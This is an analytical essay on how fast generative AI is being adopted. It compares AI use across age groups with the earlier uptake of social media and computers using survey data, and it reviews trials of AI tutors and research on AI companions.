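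*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the share of work hours assisted by AI grew from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who used AI for work in a given week grew from 28.2% to 39.2%. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers suggests that weekly users went from using AI for about 14.5% of their work hours to about 16%. Most of the growth therefore came from additional users rather than longer use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls use at work "widespread but shallow".

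The 1984 questions did not cover hours of computer use at work, so nobody can make the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor want. But for computers in 1984 to match AI's 4.1% of work hours in 2024, the quarter of workers who used them would have needed to spend about 16% of their time on them, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. To match the 2026 figure, they would have needed about ten hours. Many of those users were secretaries and other office staff, some of whom would have used computers for far more than ten hours a week. So Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hours at work, but they are probably wrong about life outside work, where only 5% of people used a computer in 1984 and even heavy use by so few would have amounted to little time across the population.

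Hours are becoming a poorer measure of AI use, though. Bick and colleagues ask how long people spend "actively using" it. A programmer who spends ten minutes giving an AI agent a day's work, which it then does unattended, would report ten minutes. As more people use such agents, AI could do a growing share of tasks while the hours people report hardly change.

### Days to a million users

The most widely shared evidence that people are adopting AI quickly is a chart of how long products took to reach a million users. In the best-known version, ChatGPT took five days, Instagram two and a half months and Netflix three and a half years.

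The products had very different potential audiences. Netflix began as a paid service that mailed DVDs to Americans who owned a DVD player. Facebook, which took ten months to reach a million users, at first admitted only students at certain universities. ChatGPT was free and open to much of the world. Roughly five billion people were online at the time, so a million users was about 0.02% of them.

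A threshold that low is reached at the very start of the S-shaped curve, too early to show where adoption will level off or whether people will keep using the product. Meta's social network Threads passed 100 million sign-ups in five days in July 2023, partly because people could join with their Instagram accounts. Within weeks it had lost more than half of those users. Nobody could have known from ChatGPT's first five days that it would keep growing.

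Guterres's comparison uses a billion users instead of a million, which is a much better threshold because a billion people are a substantial share of humanity and few fads reach that many. But reaching a billion users was a different task for each technology. During the internet's 15 years, companies had to lay cables and sell computers and modems to people who had never owned them, while AI companies could use that equipment from the start.

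## How age groups took up social media and AI

A national adoption rate averages over people of very different ages. In 2010, 46% of American adults used social media, but the rate was 78% among adults under 30 and 11% among those aged 65 and over. Social media has existed long enough to test whether older people mostly don't take up new technology, so that a country's habits can change only as one generation replaces another. Chatbots are too new for that test, but early figures already rule out some claims about them.

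### Sixteen years of social media

*Social Media Usage* (Perrin, 2015) combined 27 American surveys from 2005 to 2015, with about 62,000 interviews in all. The table continues that series with later telephone surveys by Pew Research Center, ending with *Social Media Use in 2021* (2021), the last comparable survey.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
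| 2005 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 2006 | 41% | 6% | 3% | 0% | 11% |
| 2008 | 63% | 27% | 9% | 2% | 25% |
| 2009 | 72% | 44% | 22% | 7% | 38% |
| 2010 | 78% | 53% | 33% | 11% | 46% |
| 2011 | 80% | 60% | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| 2012 | 83% | 67% | 43% | 19% | 55% |
| 2013 | 88% | 73% | 52% | 26% | 62% |
| 2015 | 90% | 77% | 51% | 35% | 65% |
| 2016 | 86% | 80% | 64% | 34% | 69% |
| 2018 | 88% | 78% | 64% | 37% | 69% |
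| 2019 | 90% | 82% | 69% | 40% | 72% |
| 2021 | 84% | 81% | 73% | 45% | 72% |

In 2006, mainly young adults used social media. Use among adults under 30 had more than tripled in a year, while hardly anyone older had joined. The other groups followed in order of age. Use passed 40% among adults under 30 in 2006, among those aged 30 to 49 in 2009, and among those aged 50 to 64 in 2012. Adults 65 and older reached 40% only in 2019, 13 years after the youngest group.

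By 2021, the three age groups under 65 were within 11 percentage points of each other. The drop among the youngest group between 2019 and 2021 may not be real, because the 2021 survey had only 1,502 respondents, and only some of them were under 30.

Newer figures don't extend the table, because they cover individual platforms rather than social media in general. Pew also stopped relying on telephone interviews in 2023, and people may answer differently on paper or online. This is how the largest platforms and two of the more youthful ones stood in 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026):

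| Platform | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 95% | 91% | 85% | 65% |
| Facebook | 69% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Instagram | 79% | 64% | 41% | 21% |
| TikTok | 65% | 45% | 31% | 11% |
| Snapchat | 56% | 33% | 13% | 4% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is 10 percentage points for Facebook and 54 for TikTok. Daily use differs in the same way. *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that 49% of adults under 30 and 45% of those 65 and over visited Facebook every day, compared with 47% and 5% for TikTok. Older people took up social media, but largely the platforms that had been popular with younger people ten years earlier. A survey question about "any social media site" does not distinguish between a grandmother on Facebook and her grandson on TikTok. It would be fine for estimating how many people a public health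 message could reach, but poor for deciding who needs protecting from TikTok.

### How much came from people changing their habits

The table roughly tracks birth cohorts, but not individuals, because each survey interviewed different people. For example, people aged 30 to 49 in 2005 were 46 to 65 in 2021, which nearly matches the 50-to-64 group.

| Age in 2005 | Age in 2021 | Used social media in 2005 | Rate in the closest age group in 2021 |
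|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 34–45 | 12% | 81% |
| 30–49 | 46–65 | 8% | 73% |
| 50–64 | 66–80 | 5% | 45% |

These are enormous changes among people who were already adults when social media appeared. Even in the oldest row, use increased about ninefold.

A rough calculation can separate how much of the rise from 7% to 72% came from people changing their habits and how much from younger cohorts replacing older ones. If adults live from 18 to about 80, with equal numbers at every age and no immigration, the 16 birth years that reached adulthood after 2005 made up 16/62, or about 26%, of adults in 2021. If 84% of them used social media, they accounted for 22 of the 72 points. The other 50 points came from the 74% of adults who were already adults in 2005, so about 68% of that group must have been users. About 8% of the same people used social media in 2005, slightly more than the average for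 all adults that year, because those who died before 2021 were mostly old and seldom used it.

Changes among existing adults therefore added 0.74 × (68 − 8), or about 44 points. Replacing people who died with new adults added the remaining 21 points. So about two thirds of the rise came from existing adults changing their habits.

Even that estimate overstates the effect of cohort replacement, because it attributes the new adults' high rate entirely to their having been born later. Young people in 2005 weren't using social media much either. If the new adults had used it at the same rate as 18- to 29-year-olds did in 2005, which was 12%, replacement would have added only about two percentage points. Nearly all of the rise depended on something that happened after 2005, such as better platforms, cheaper phones, and friends who had already joined.

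Generational replacement alone would also have raised social media use far more slowly. If nobody who was an adult in 2005 had started or stopped using social media, and 84% of every new cohort had used it, the national rate would have reached 72% in about 2057 instead of 2019.

Replacement matters more once the fast phase of adoption is over. Between 2015 and 2021 the national rate rose by only seven points. On the same assumptions about births and deaths, new adults, 84% of whom used social media, replaced about a tenth of the population, mostly older people, of whom around 35% did. That would account for about five of the seven points. Sampling error makes this estimate uncertain, but the pattern is plausible. By 2015 most people who were going to be persuaded had already joined, so further growth depended partly on younger people replacing older ones.

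### Why the three effects can't be fully separated

The calculation shows which people changed, but not why. Age, period and cohort effects could each explain part of the rise, and they are tied together because birth year is just survey year minus age. Suppose each effect is a steady trend:

use = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Here a is the effect of being a year older, p the effect of living a year later, and c the effect of being born a year later. An analyst can add any number k to both a and c and subtract it from p, and the equation will still predict the same figures.

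Social media use among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 5% to 73% in 16 years, or about four points a year. One explanation is a pure period effect, in which everybody's use rises by four points a year whatever their age. Another is that there is no period effect, but people gain four points with each birthday, and each birth year has a rate four points higher than the one before at the same age. Both explanations predict the same rise at every age and within every birth cohort.

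For social media, the second version makes little sense because it implies that people join Facebook as they grow older and that the date has no effect, yet nobody could join before Facebook existed. Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. The share of adults under 30 using social media rose from 12% to 41% in one year, which is too fast to be explained by people aging or by a new generation reaching adulthood.

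Chatbot use is harder to interpret because an age effect and a cohort effect are both plausible, and two surveys only two years apart can't show whether students keep using chatbots after they graduate.

### Chatbots in the United States

Pew Research Center gives these shares of adults who use chatbots:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% | 33% |
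| 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% | 49% |

The question changed between the 2024 and 2026 surveys. The 2024 survey asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, but only if they had heard at least a little about chatbots. The 2026 figures are for people who say they "ever use" them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should count in the first survey but probably not in the second, which would make growth look too small. The 2024 screening may have made growth look too large, since a similar question made Bick and colleagues miss some users. In 2026 only 70% of the oldest group had heard at least a little about chatbots, compared with 95% of the youngest, so screening probably affected older people more and could explain some of their apparent rise.

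Use rose most among people aged 30 to 49, who gained 20 points and nearly caught up with adults under 30. They are also at least as likely as adults under 30 to use chatbots daily, at 34% compared with 31%. Among people aged 65 and over, 7% use them daily. Dividing daily use by overall use suggests that about half of chatbot users under 50 use them every day, compared with three in ten users aged 65 and over.

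The two oldest groups were each roughly two years behind the next younger group. In 2026, people aged 50 to 64 were at 42%, almost exactly where those aged 30 to 49 had been in 2024. Those aged 65 and over had nearly reached the 2024 level of the 50-to-64 group. With social media, each group took about three years to make the same rise from a similar starting level.

### One gap, several headlines

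Most news stories about age and AI compare the youngest group with the oldest. They can subtract one share from the other (the gap in points), divide one by the other (the ratio), or compare log-odds. A group's odds are its users divided by its non-users, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. In 2024, the log-odds were ln(55/45), or 0.2, for adults under 30 and ln(12/88), or −2.0, for those aged 65 and over, a gap of 2.2.

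| Measure | 2024 | 2026 | A headline it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in points | 43 | 43 | Age gap in AI use hasn't budged |
| Ratio of users | 4.6 | 2.9 | Older Americans are catching up on AI |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.2 | 1.9 | Age gap in AI use narrows slightly |

Comparing non-users in the same figures makes older Americans appear to be falling further behind. The oldest group was 2.0 times as likely as the youngest not to use chatbots in 2024, and 2.3 times as likely in 2026.

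These headlines are all arithmetically correct. They differ because they use measures that change in different ways as a technology spreads. If two groups follow identical logistic (S-shaped) curves towards 100% but the older group starts later, the gap between their log-odds stays constant, because log-odds rise in a straight line along a logistic curve. With a gap of 2, the older group is at 1.5% when the younger reaches 10%, at 27% when the younger reaches 73%, and at 72% when the younger reaches 95%. The gap in percentage points grows from 8.5 to 46 and then shrinks to 23, and the ratio falls from 6.8 to 2.7 to 1.3, even though the older group follows the same path with the same delay throughout.

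A falling ratio is therefore very weak evidence that older people are doing anything unusual. If the log-odds gap had stayed at 2.2, about 18% of people aged 65 and over would have been using chatbots in 2026, and the ratio would still have fallen to 3.7. The actual share was 23%, slightly more than if they had followed the younger group's path, but sampling error could account for the difference. In a Pew panel survey of similar size, Gottfried and Park report margins of error of about four percentage points for adults under 30 and three for those aged 65 and over. With similar margins in both years, the fall in the log-odds gap could easily be due to chance, though the fall in the ratio probably isn't.

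Log-odds seem to be the best of these measures for judging whether older people are following the same path as younger ones. For most practical decisions, the plain percentages are more useful. A tax office considering replacing its telephone line with a chatbot should care that 77% of people aged 65 and over don't use one, however the ratio has changed.

### Young Europeans and students

The age gap looks wider in Europe. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union used generative AI in 2025, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74 and 33% overall. These figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones because the age groups differ and, as Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026) explains, the European question covered only tools used to create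 content in the previous three months. The survey sampled around 330,000 people.

Eurostat first asked about generative AI in 2025, so its figures can't show whether the gap between age groups is growing. The Brussels Times' *AI use in young Europeans surges, widening gap with older generations* (2026) describes two trends in its headline from one year's data.

The article's figures on what people use AI for are more interesting, because they bear on whether the gap comes from age or cohort:

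| Purpose | Ages 16–24 | Ages 16–74 |
|---|---|---|
| Private use | 44.2% | 25.1% |
| Formal education | 39.3% | 9.4% |
| Work | 15.8% | 15.1% |

Young Europeans' lead in using AI is largest in education, which most people eventually leave. Unless they find other uses for AI, much of their overall lead should disappear as they get older. The gap in private use could be either an age or a cohort effect. There is hardly any gap at work, but many people under 25 don't have jobs yet, so this probably understates how readily young workers use AI.

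Country matters as much as age in some comparisons. The Brussels Times reports that 83.5% of 16- to 24-year-olds in Greece used generative AI, compared with 44.1% in Romania. In Denmark, 48% of everyone aged 16 to 74 used it, so young Romanians were slightly less likely to use it than Danes overall. These differences make it hard to describe young people as a single generation that grew up with AI.

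Students at some colleges have taken up generative AI at much higher rates than other people their age. For *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2026), Contractor and Reyes surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. They found that 82.5% used generative AI for academic work, up from under 10% before spring 2023 and about 39% by autumn 2023. They surveyed students only once, so the earlier figures presumably rely on students' memories.

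Only about a quarter of Middlebury's 2,760 students responded, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. But a separate student-run survey, answered by 37% of the students, found a similar rate of use in classes, 85.2%. Contractor and Reyes also cite similar figures from other surveys, including 87.5% at Harvard in spring 2024 and 88% among British undergraduates for assessed work. How often students used AI varied widely. At Middlebury, 10.6% used it daily or almost daily, while 23.5% used it only a few times a semester. Use also differed by field, at 87.4% in the natural sciences and 53.8% in literature.

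Adoption rates at Middlebury of roughly 10%, 39% and 82.5% over two years fit a logistic curve fairly well, with a growth rate (b) of nearly 2, about twice that of hybrid corn in Iowa. Contractor and Reyes contrast this rapid adoption with the S-shaped curves of earlier technologies, which seems unnecessary because a logistic curve is also S-shaped. A college is close to ideal for fast adoption because students share the same tasks, see each other constantly and already own the equipment, and few need permission to open an account. Little of this applies to people in their twenties who drive vans or work in care homes, so Middlebury is a poor guide to what young people in general will do.

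Surveys of volunteers can overstate how many people use AI. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 adults in Italy, recruited through newspapers, social media and messaging apps. Based on its counts, 92% of respondents aged 18 to 34 and 61% of those aged 65 and over had used a generative AI chatbot in the previous year. Across all ages the figure was 80%, while Eurostat puts use in Italy at 20%. Eurostat asks only about the previous three months, but that can't explain a fourfold difference. People who volunteer for an online survey about AI tend to use AI, and 69% of these volunteers were graduates. The decline with age is believable because other surveys find it too, but the percentages are a poor guide to AI use among Italians in general.

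### At work the young have a smaller lead

In a working paper, Bick and colleagues compared workers who used computers for their jobs in 1984 with those who used generative AI for theirs in 2024.

| Age | Computers, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24.8% | 28.7% |
| 30–39 | 29.5% | 31.0% |
| 40–49 | 24.6% | 30.5% |
| 50–64 | 19.4% | 17.5% |

In both years, workers in their thirties led and those over 50 came last. The youngest workers did not have the large lead that young people had on social media in 2006. Pew found a similar pattern in 2026. Among employed adults, 41% of those under 30 and 43% of those aged 30 to 49 used chatbots for tasks at work, compared with 29% of those aged 50 to 64. People's jobs probably explain much of this. A 22-year-old who is comfortable with chatbots may work in a shop and have little use for them there, while a 38-year-old manager may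 spend half the day writing emails, which a chatbot can help with.

In both years, the oldest group of workers used the new technology less than the youngest, by 5 points for computers and 11 for AI. The AI figures predate Bick and colleagues' correction for the order of their questions. Contractor and Reyes, citing the published version, say workers under 30 were twice as likely to use AI as those aged 50 to 64, which would make the gap wider.

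People in their twenties who used an office computer in 1984 were in their sixties by 2024. Those still working mostly belonged to the age group that used AI least. Being ahead with computers evidently didn't keep this cohort ahead with AI, which counts against the idea that some generations are simply good with technology.

In South Korea, AI use at work falls much more steeply with age. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in May and June 2025 and found that 51.8% had used generative AI for work. With occupation, industry, education, income and several other characteristics held constant, workers in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI than those in their fifties. The gap with workers in their fifties was 23 points for those in their thirties and 14 for those in their forties.

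Differences in occupation therefore can't explain most of the Korean gap, though finer differences between jobs in the same occupational category might. Suh and Oh think the result fits the "digital native" hypothesis, that people who grew up with digital technology find new tools easier to learn. It also fits an age effect, since workers in their twenties are early in their careers, when they have more to learn and fewer settled routines. One survey can't separate these explanations, even if it controls for other characteristics, because the most recently born workers are also the youngest.

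### Comparing technologies at the same level of use

Comparisons of age gaps, like comparisons of speed, depend on the start date chosen for each technology. The age gap in AI use three years after ChatGPT's release could be larger or smaller than the gap in social media use three years after Facebook's launch simply because one technology had spread further by then.

In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) finds the year when a country's internet use was closest to its overall rate of generative AI use in 2025. This avoids having to choose a start date. If the two rates are within five percentage points, Watanabe compares how unequal internet use was in that year with how unequal generative AI use was in 2025.

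Watanabe made the same comparison by education instead of age. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025, and 36.6% had used the internet in 2003. The gap between people with high and low education was about 30 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet. Sixteen of 35 countries had a suitable matching year for internet use, and in 15 of them the gap was smaller for AI. The median gap was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 for the internet.

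The size of that difference is less certain than its direction. Far more Europeans have higher education now than in 2003, so the same national average can come from quite different rates in each education group. When Watanabe took account of this, the AI gap was only 10 to 11 points smaller, and just seven or eight countries could be matched. The main comparison excludes most countries where the internet spread early, including Germany, France and Sweden, because their internet use was already above the 2025 rate for AI when their records began. The result for ratios also weakened under several checks.

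Age also affects the education figures, because surveys classify people by the education they have completed, so a 17-year-old at school counts as having a low level of education. In Czechia, 47.2% of the low-education group used generative AI, compared with 35.4% nationally, probably because that group contains so many teenagers. In Watanabe, the closest thing to an age comparison is the data on students. In the matched countries, the median share of students using the technology was 85.7% for the internet and 85.5% for generative AI.

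Eurostat's AI figures could be matched by age with its earlier internet figures in the same way, but Watanabe doesn't report that comparison. The American surveys of social media and chatbots allow a rougher one. Chatbot use was 33% in 2024, close to the 36% that Pew Research Center recorded for social media in April 2009. It was 49% in 2026, close to social media's 50% in 2011.

| Technology and date | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
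|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, April 2009 | 36% | 70% | 42% | 20% | 5% | 65 | 14.0 | 3.8 |
| Chatbots, 2024 | 33% | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% | 43 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Social media, 2011 | 50% | 80% | 60% | 37% | 13% | 67 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| Chatbots, 2026 | 49% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% | 43 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Here all the measures show a smaller gap between the youngest and oldest adults for chatbots than for social media at a similar level of use. Chatbots have spread less among the youngest adults and more among the oldest, and these differences are far too large to be sampling error. The two middle groups have nearly the same rates for both technologies.

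Age gaps don't necessarily shrink with each new technology. In 1984, 25% of workers used computers, close to the 27% who used AI in 2024, but the age gap was larger for AI. The social media comparison also has weaknesses. Telephone interviews and an online panel may reach different kinds of older people, and the questions were worded differently.

The age gap is probably smaller for chatbots than it was for social media because older people no longer have to get online first. In May 2011 only 78% of American adults used the internet, according to figures that Gottfried and Park reproduce, compared with 96% in 2025. For many people over 65 in 2011, joining Facebook meant buying a computer and learning to use it. Many of those over 65 in 2026 had done that in middle age, so part of the smaller gap is a cohort effect. Someone who turned 70 in 2026 was 55 in 2011, when 37% of people aged 50 to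 64 already used social media.

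## Does using a technology mean having adapted to it?

The age gap in chatbot use is smaller than the gap in social media use was at a similar level of adoption. This is reassuring only if people adapt to a technology by using it. Many people assume that the young adapt without trying because they grow up with the technology.

### Six things to measure

The fifteen-year-old who uses a chatbot for her French homework may have adapted to it well or badly. A researcher could look at six things to find out which.

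| What to measure | What it would mean for her | How well existing surveys cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | She has a phone and an account | Well |
| Use | She opens the chatbot four evenings a week | Well, though estimates of hours are rough |
| Skill | She can spot a grammar rule that the chatbot has invented | Tests cover pupils' general computer skills, but most AI surveys ask only about confidence |
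| Judgement | She writes her own draft before asking for corrections | Poorly, mostly by asking people why they use AI |
| Shared norms | Her class agrees that handing in a chatbot's essay is cheating | Rarely |
| Harm avoided | She can still write French in an exam | Hardly at all, since this takes experiments or years of follow-up |

Only the last row matches Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation, which is less damage from the same amount of use. Skill, judgement and norms may help people adapt. People can also adapt to a technology without using it. If a pensioner who has never opened a chatbot hangs up on a clone of her grandson's voice and rings him instead, she has adapted to AI, but adoption figures don't record it.

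In their Italian survey, Savoldi and colleagues asked users what they wanted from a chatbot, which gives some indication of users' judgement. People with some training in AI were more likely to use one for learning, creating content or finding ideas. Training and competence made little difference to whether people used one for companionship or to look things up. This suggests that people can learn to use AI more purposefully, although those who sought training may already have had a purpose in mind.

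### Digital natives

In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants* (2001), the American writer and game designer Marc Prensky argued that students who had grown up with computers and video games think and process information fundamentally differently from their elders. He said older people could learn to use the technology but would keep an "accent", such as phoning someone to check that an email had arrived. He thought schools had to change to suit these students, and suggested teaching through games. He relied largely on anecdotes and on rough estimates of how many hours students spent on games, television and books.

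Sue Bennett, Karl Maton and Lisa Kervin reviewed the evidence in *The 'Digital Natives' Debate* (2008). In one survey of more than 4,000 American students, most used email and word processors, but only about 21% made their own content for the web. They found that young people varied too much to be treated as one generation with the same skills. They also compared the debate to a moral panic, because its urgent language made anyone who asked for evidence look out of touch. Prensky himself later wrote about "digital wisdom", which people of any age can acquire.

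*An International Perspective on Digital Literacy* (Fraillon, 2024) reports the 2023 results of a later and much larger test, the International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS). It covered 132,998 eighth-grade pupils, typically about 14 years old, in 5,299 schools. Each pupil worked through two of seven half-hour modules on a computer. A module began with short tasks and ended with a longer one, such as building an itinerary for a school trip from several sources of information.

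On average across countries, 24% of pupils didn't reach the lowest of the four levels, which means they could carry out only the simplest commands when told exactly what to do. Another 27% reached only Level 1 and still needed direct instruction. So about half of pupils couldn't work independently at a basic level or make basic judgements about whether online information was credible. One percent reached Level 4, which requires pupils to evaluate information well as they search and write.

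On average, more than four in five of the same pupils said they could do a range of computer tasks moderately or very well. So for a typical task, at least three in ten must have called themselves capable but scored below Level 2. Within the same country, more confident pupils did score higher than less confident ones. Confidence therefore seems to be a fair guide to who is better at using computers, but not to whether they are good enough.

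ICILS tested eighth-graders in 2013, 2018 and 2023, so it also allows a comparison between cohorts. No country that took part in both 2013 and 2023 improved, according to *ICILS 2023 International Report results and resources now available online* (2024) from IEA, the research association that runs the study. If growing up with technology were enough, the later pupils should have done better. The American average fell from 519 in 2018 to 482 in 2023, and a quarter of American pupils didn't reach Level 1, according to *U.S. Eighth-Graders' Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024) from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency. Peggy Carr, who then headed NCES, said the results raised questions about the skills of so-called digital natives.

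The decline doesn't show that devices made pupils less capable. The pandemic closed schools between the last two rounds, and scores in several other international tests fell over the same period. In most countries, pupils with more years of experience on digital devices scored higher, though this may be partly because they came from richer homes. The results are much stronger evidence that experience with devices isn't enough to make pupils capable.

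These results also don't show whether 14-year-olds are better with computers than 50-year-olds, since no adults took the test. Younger adults generally did better on computer-based problems in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, but young people can be more skilled than their parents and still be badly prepared.

### Confidence and pessimism about AI

No comparable test shows how well people of different ages use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) measured confidence instead, finding that 31% of American adults under 30 were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over.

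Much of that fivefold difference exists because most older people don't use chatbots at all. Dividing Pew's figures by the share of users in each age group gives a rather different picture:

| Age | Very confident, all adults | Very confident, users only | Users who say chatbots help their creativity | Users who say chatbots hurt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 47% | 38% | 30% |
| 30–49 | 23% | 38% | 44% | 23% |
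| 50–64 | 12% | 29% | 48% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 6% | 26% | 43% | 9% |

The youngest users are less than twice as likely as the oldest to be very confident. Even that gap may overstate any difference in skill, given how pupils rated themselves in ICILS.

Young users are also more than three times as likely as the oldest users to say that chatbots hurt their creativity. Chatbots may do young users more harm, which would suggest they have adapted less well. Or young users may be better at noticing harm, which would be a sign of good judgement and suggest they have adapted better. A survey of opinions can't show which explanation is right. It would help to know whether people who notice a problem then change how they use chatbots.

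The same ambiguity affects pessimism about AI in general, which is most common among adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots. They are also the most likely to expect AI to harm them personally, at 37% compared with 28% of people aged 65 and over. They are 13 points more likely than the oldest group to expect AI to harm society, but part of that gap comes from older people being unsure. Without the "not sure" answers, the gap is 8 points, with 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expecting harm.

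Heavy use doesn't necessarily make people pessimistic. Adults aged 30 to 49 are at least as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots daily, yet they are about as pessimistic as people aged 50 to 64. Something else about being under 30, such as looking for a first job, may matter more.

### AI tutors in different classrooms

Trials of AI tutors come closer to measuring harm and benefit, because they compare what students achieve with and without the tool. Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

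The most encouraging of three prominent 2026 results comes from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 secondary schools. Half the mathematics classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in half their lessons. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had done. These classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on a test written by an outside company.

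Stronger pupils gained most. In the trial, a pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above average gained an estimated 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. Pupils with equal access and similar hours of use could therefore benefit very unequally.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers. Over two years, pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools used it with Khan Academy's online exercises during remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict from the exercises alone.

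The usage records suggest why. Almost all pupils (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, so a survey would have found almost complete adoption. But the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was ready for a keen student, but most students didn't use it that way.

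The third trial found harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 University of Maryland instructors got an AI tutor for their courses, which had 2,379 undergraduates in total. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

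About 74% of the requests to Maryland's tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. This is consistent with students letting the tutor replace some of their effort. But final grades are an imperfect measure of learning, because a student who skips quizzes can lose marks without having learned less.

In a larger trial, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, and scores on supervised exams rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The uncertainty range was wide and only just excluded zero. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to giving instructors control, though Maryland's instructors also had some control, choosing the tutor's course materials and whether it taught directly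 or coached.

These trials differ in age group, subject, software and type of test, so they can't isolate what made AI helpful. Experiments that change only how students use AI are more informative. Gallegos gave some students guidance on using a course assistant for learning, and their final exam scores rose by 0.21 SD. In an earlier high school experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. A version that guided pupils like a tutor avoided this harm. Such guidance is adaptation in the strict sense because it gets better results from the same technology.

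Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, reports on a study of 26,000 Chinese students in which AI users did much worse in exams than non-users. The comparison can't show how much of the difference AI caused, because weaker students may choose to rely on AI more. The researchers think AI makes work feel effortless, which gives students a false sense that they have understood it. That is still plausible, and if it's right, this false sense of understanding may partly explain the confident answers in surveys.

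### AI companions

Gallup's 2026 study of young people and AI, which 404 Media covered in November, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

This correlation could arise in at least two ways. Young people might spend time with a chatbot instead of with friends, or lonely young people might turn to a chatbot when they have nobody else to talk to. In the second case, the chatbot might relieve some of their loneliness. About 93% of the sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had tried an AI companion must also have had a human friend.

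The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In Pew's American survey, 7% of adults under 30 said they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 20% said they used them for emotional support or advice. Following the same people for several years would help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Randomly offering some of them an AI companion would be a better test, though an ethics committee might reasonably hesitate to approve that for 15-year-olds.

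### Social media and teenage mental health

Researchers have argued about cause and effect for much longer with social media. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones replaced much of children's free play between about 2010 and 2015. He blames this for lost sleep, less time with friends, scattered attention and addiction. The share of Americans aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. Haidt points to similar trends in several other rich countries, especially among girls.

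Adoption alone doesn't fit his timing very well, because most young American adults were already using social media by 2008. His case depends more on how heavily young people used it, since smartphones let them carry all day what they had previously checked on a computer.

The psychologist Candice Odgers disagreed in a 2024 review of the book for *Nature*. She wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects as large as Haidt suggests and had found a mix of small, inconsistent and no associations. When studies do find a link over time, she argued, it is usually that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. She thinks hardship, violence and discrimination deserve more attention. The US National Academies also concluded in a 2023 report that the research didn't show social media causing changes in adolescent health across the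 population.

Part of the dispute is about how to interpret small associations. Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. In an older Behavioral Scientist interview, *The Need for Nuance in the Tech Use Debate*, Orben described a study in which the positive association between eating breakfast and children's well-being was three times as large as the negative association between heavy technology use and well-being. She compared asking whether technology is bad for people to asking whether eating is.

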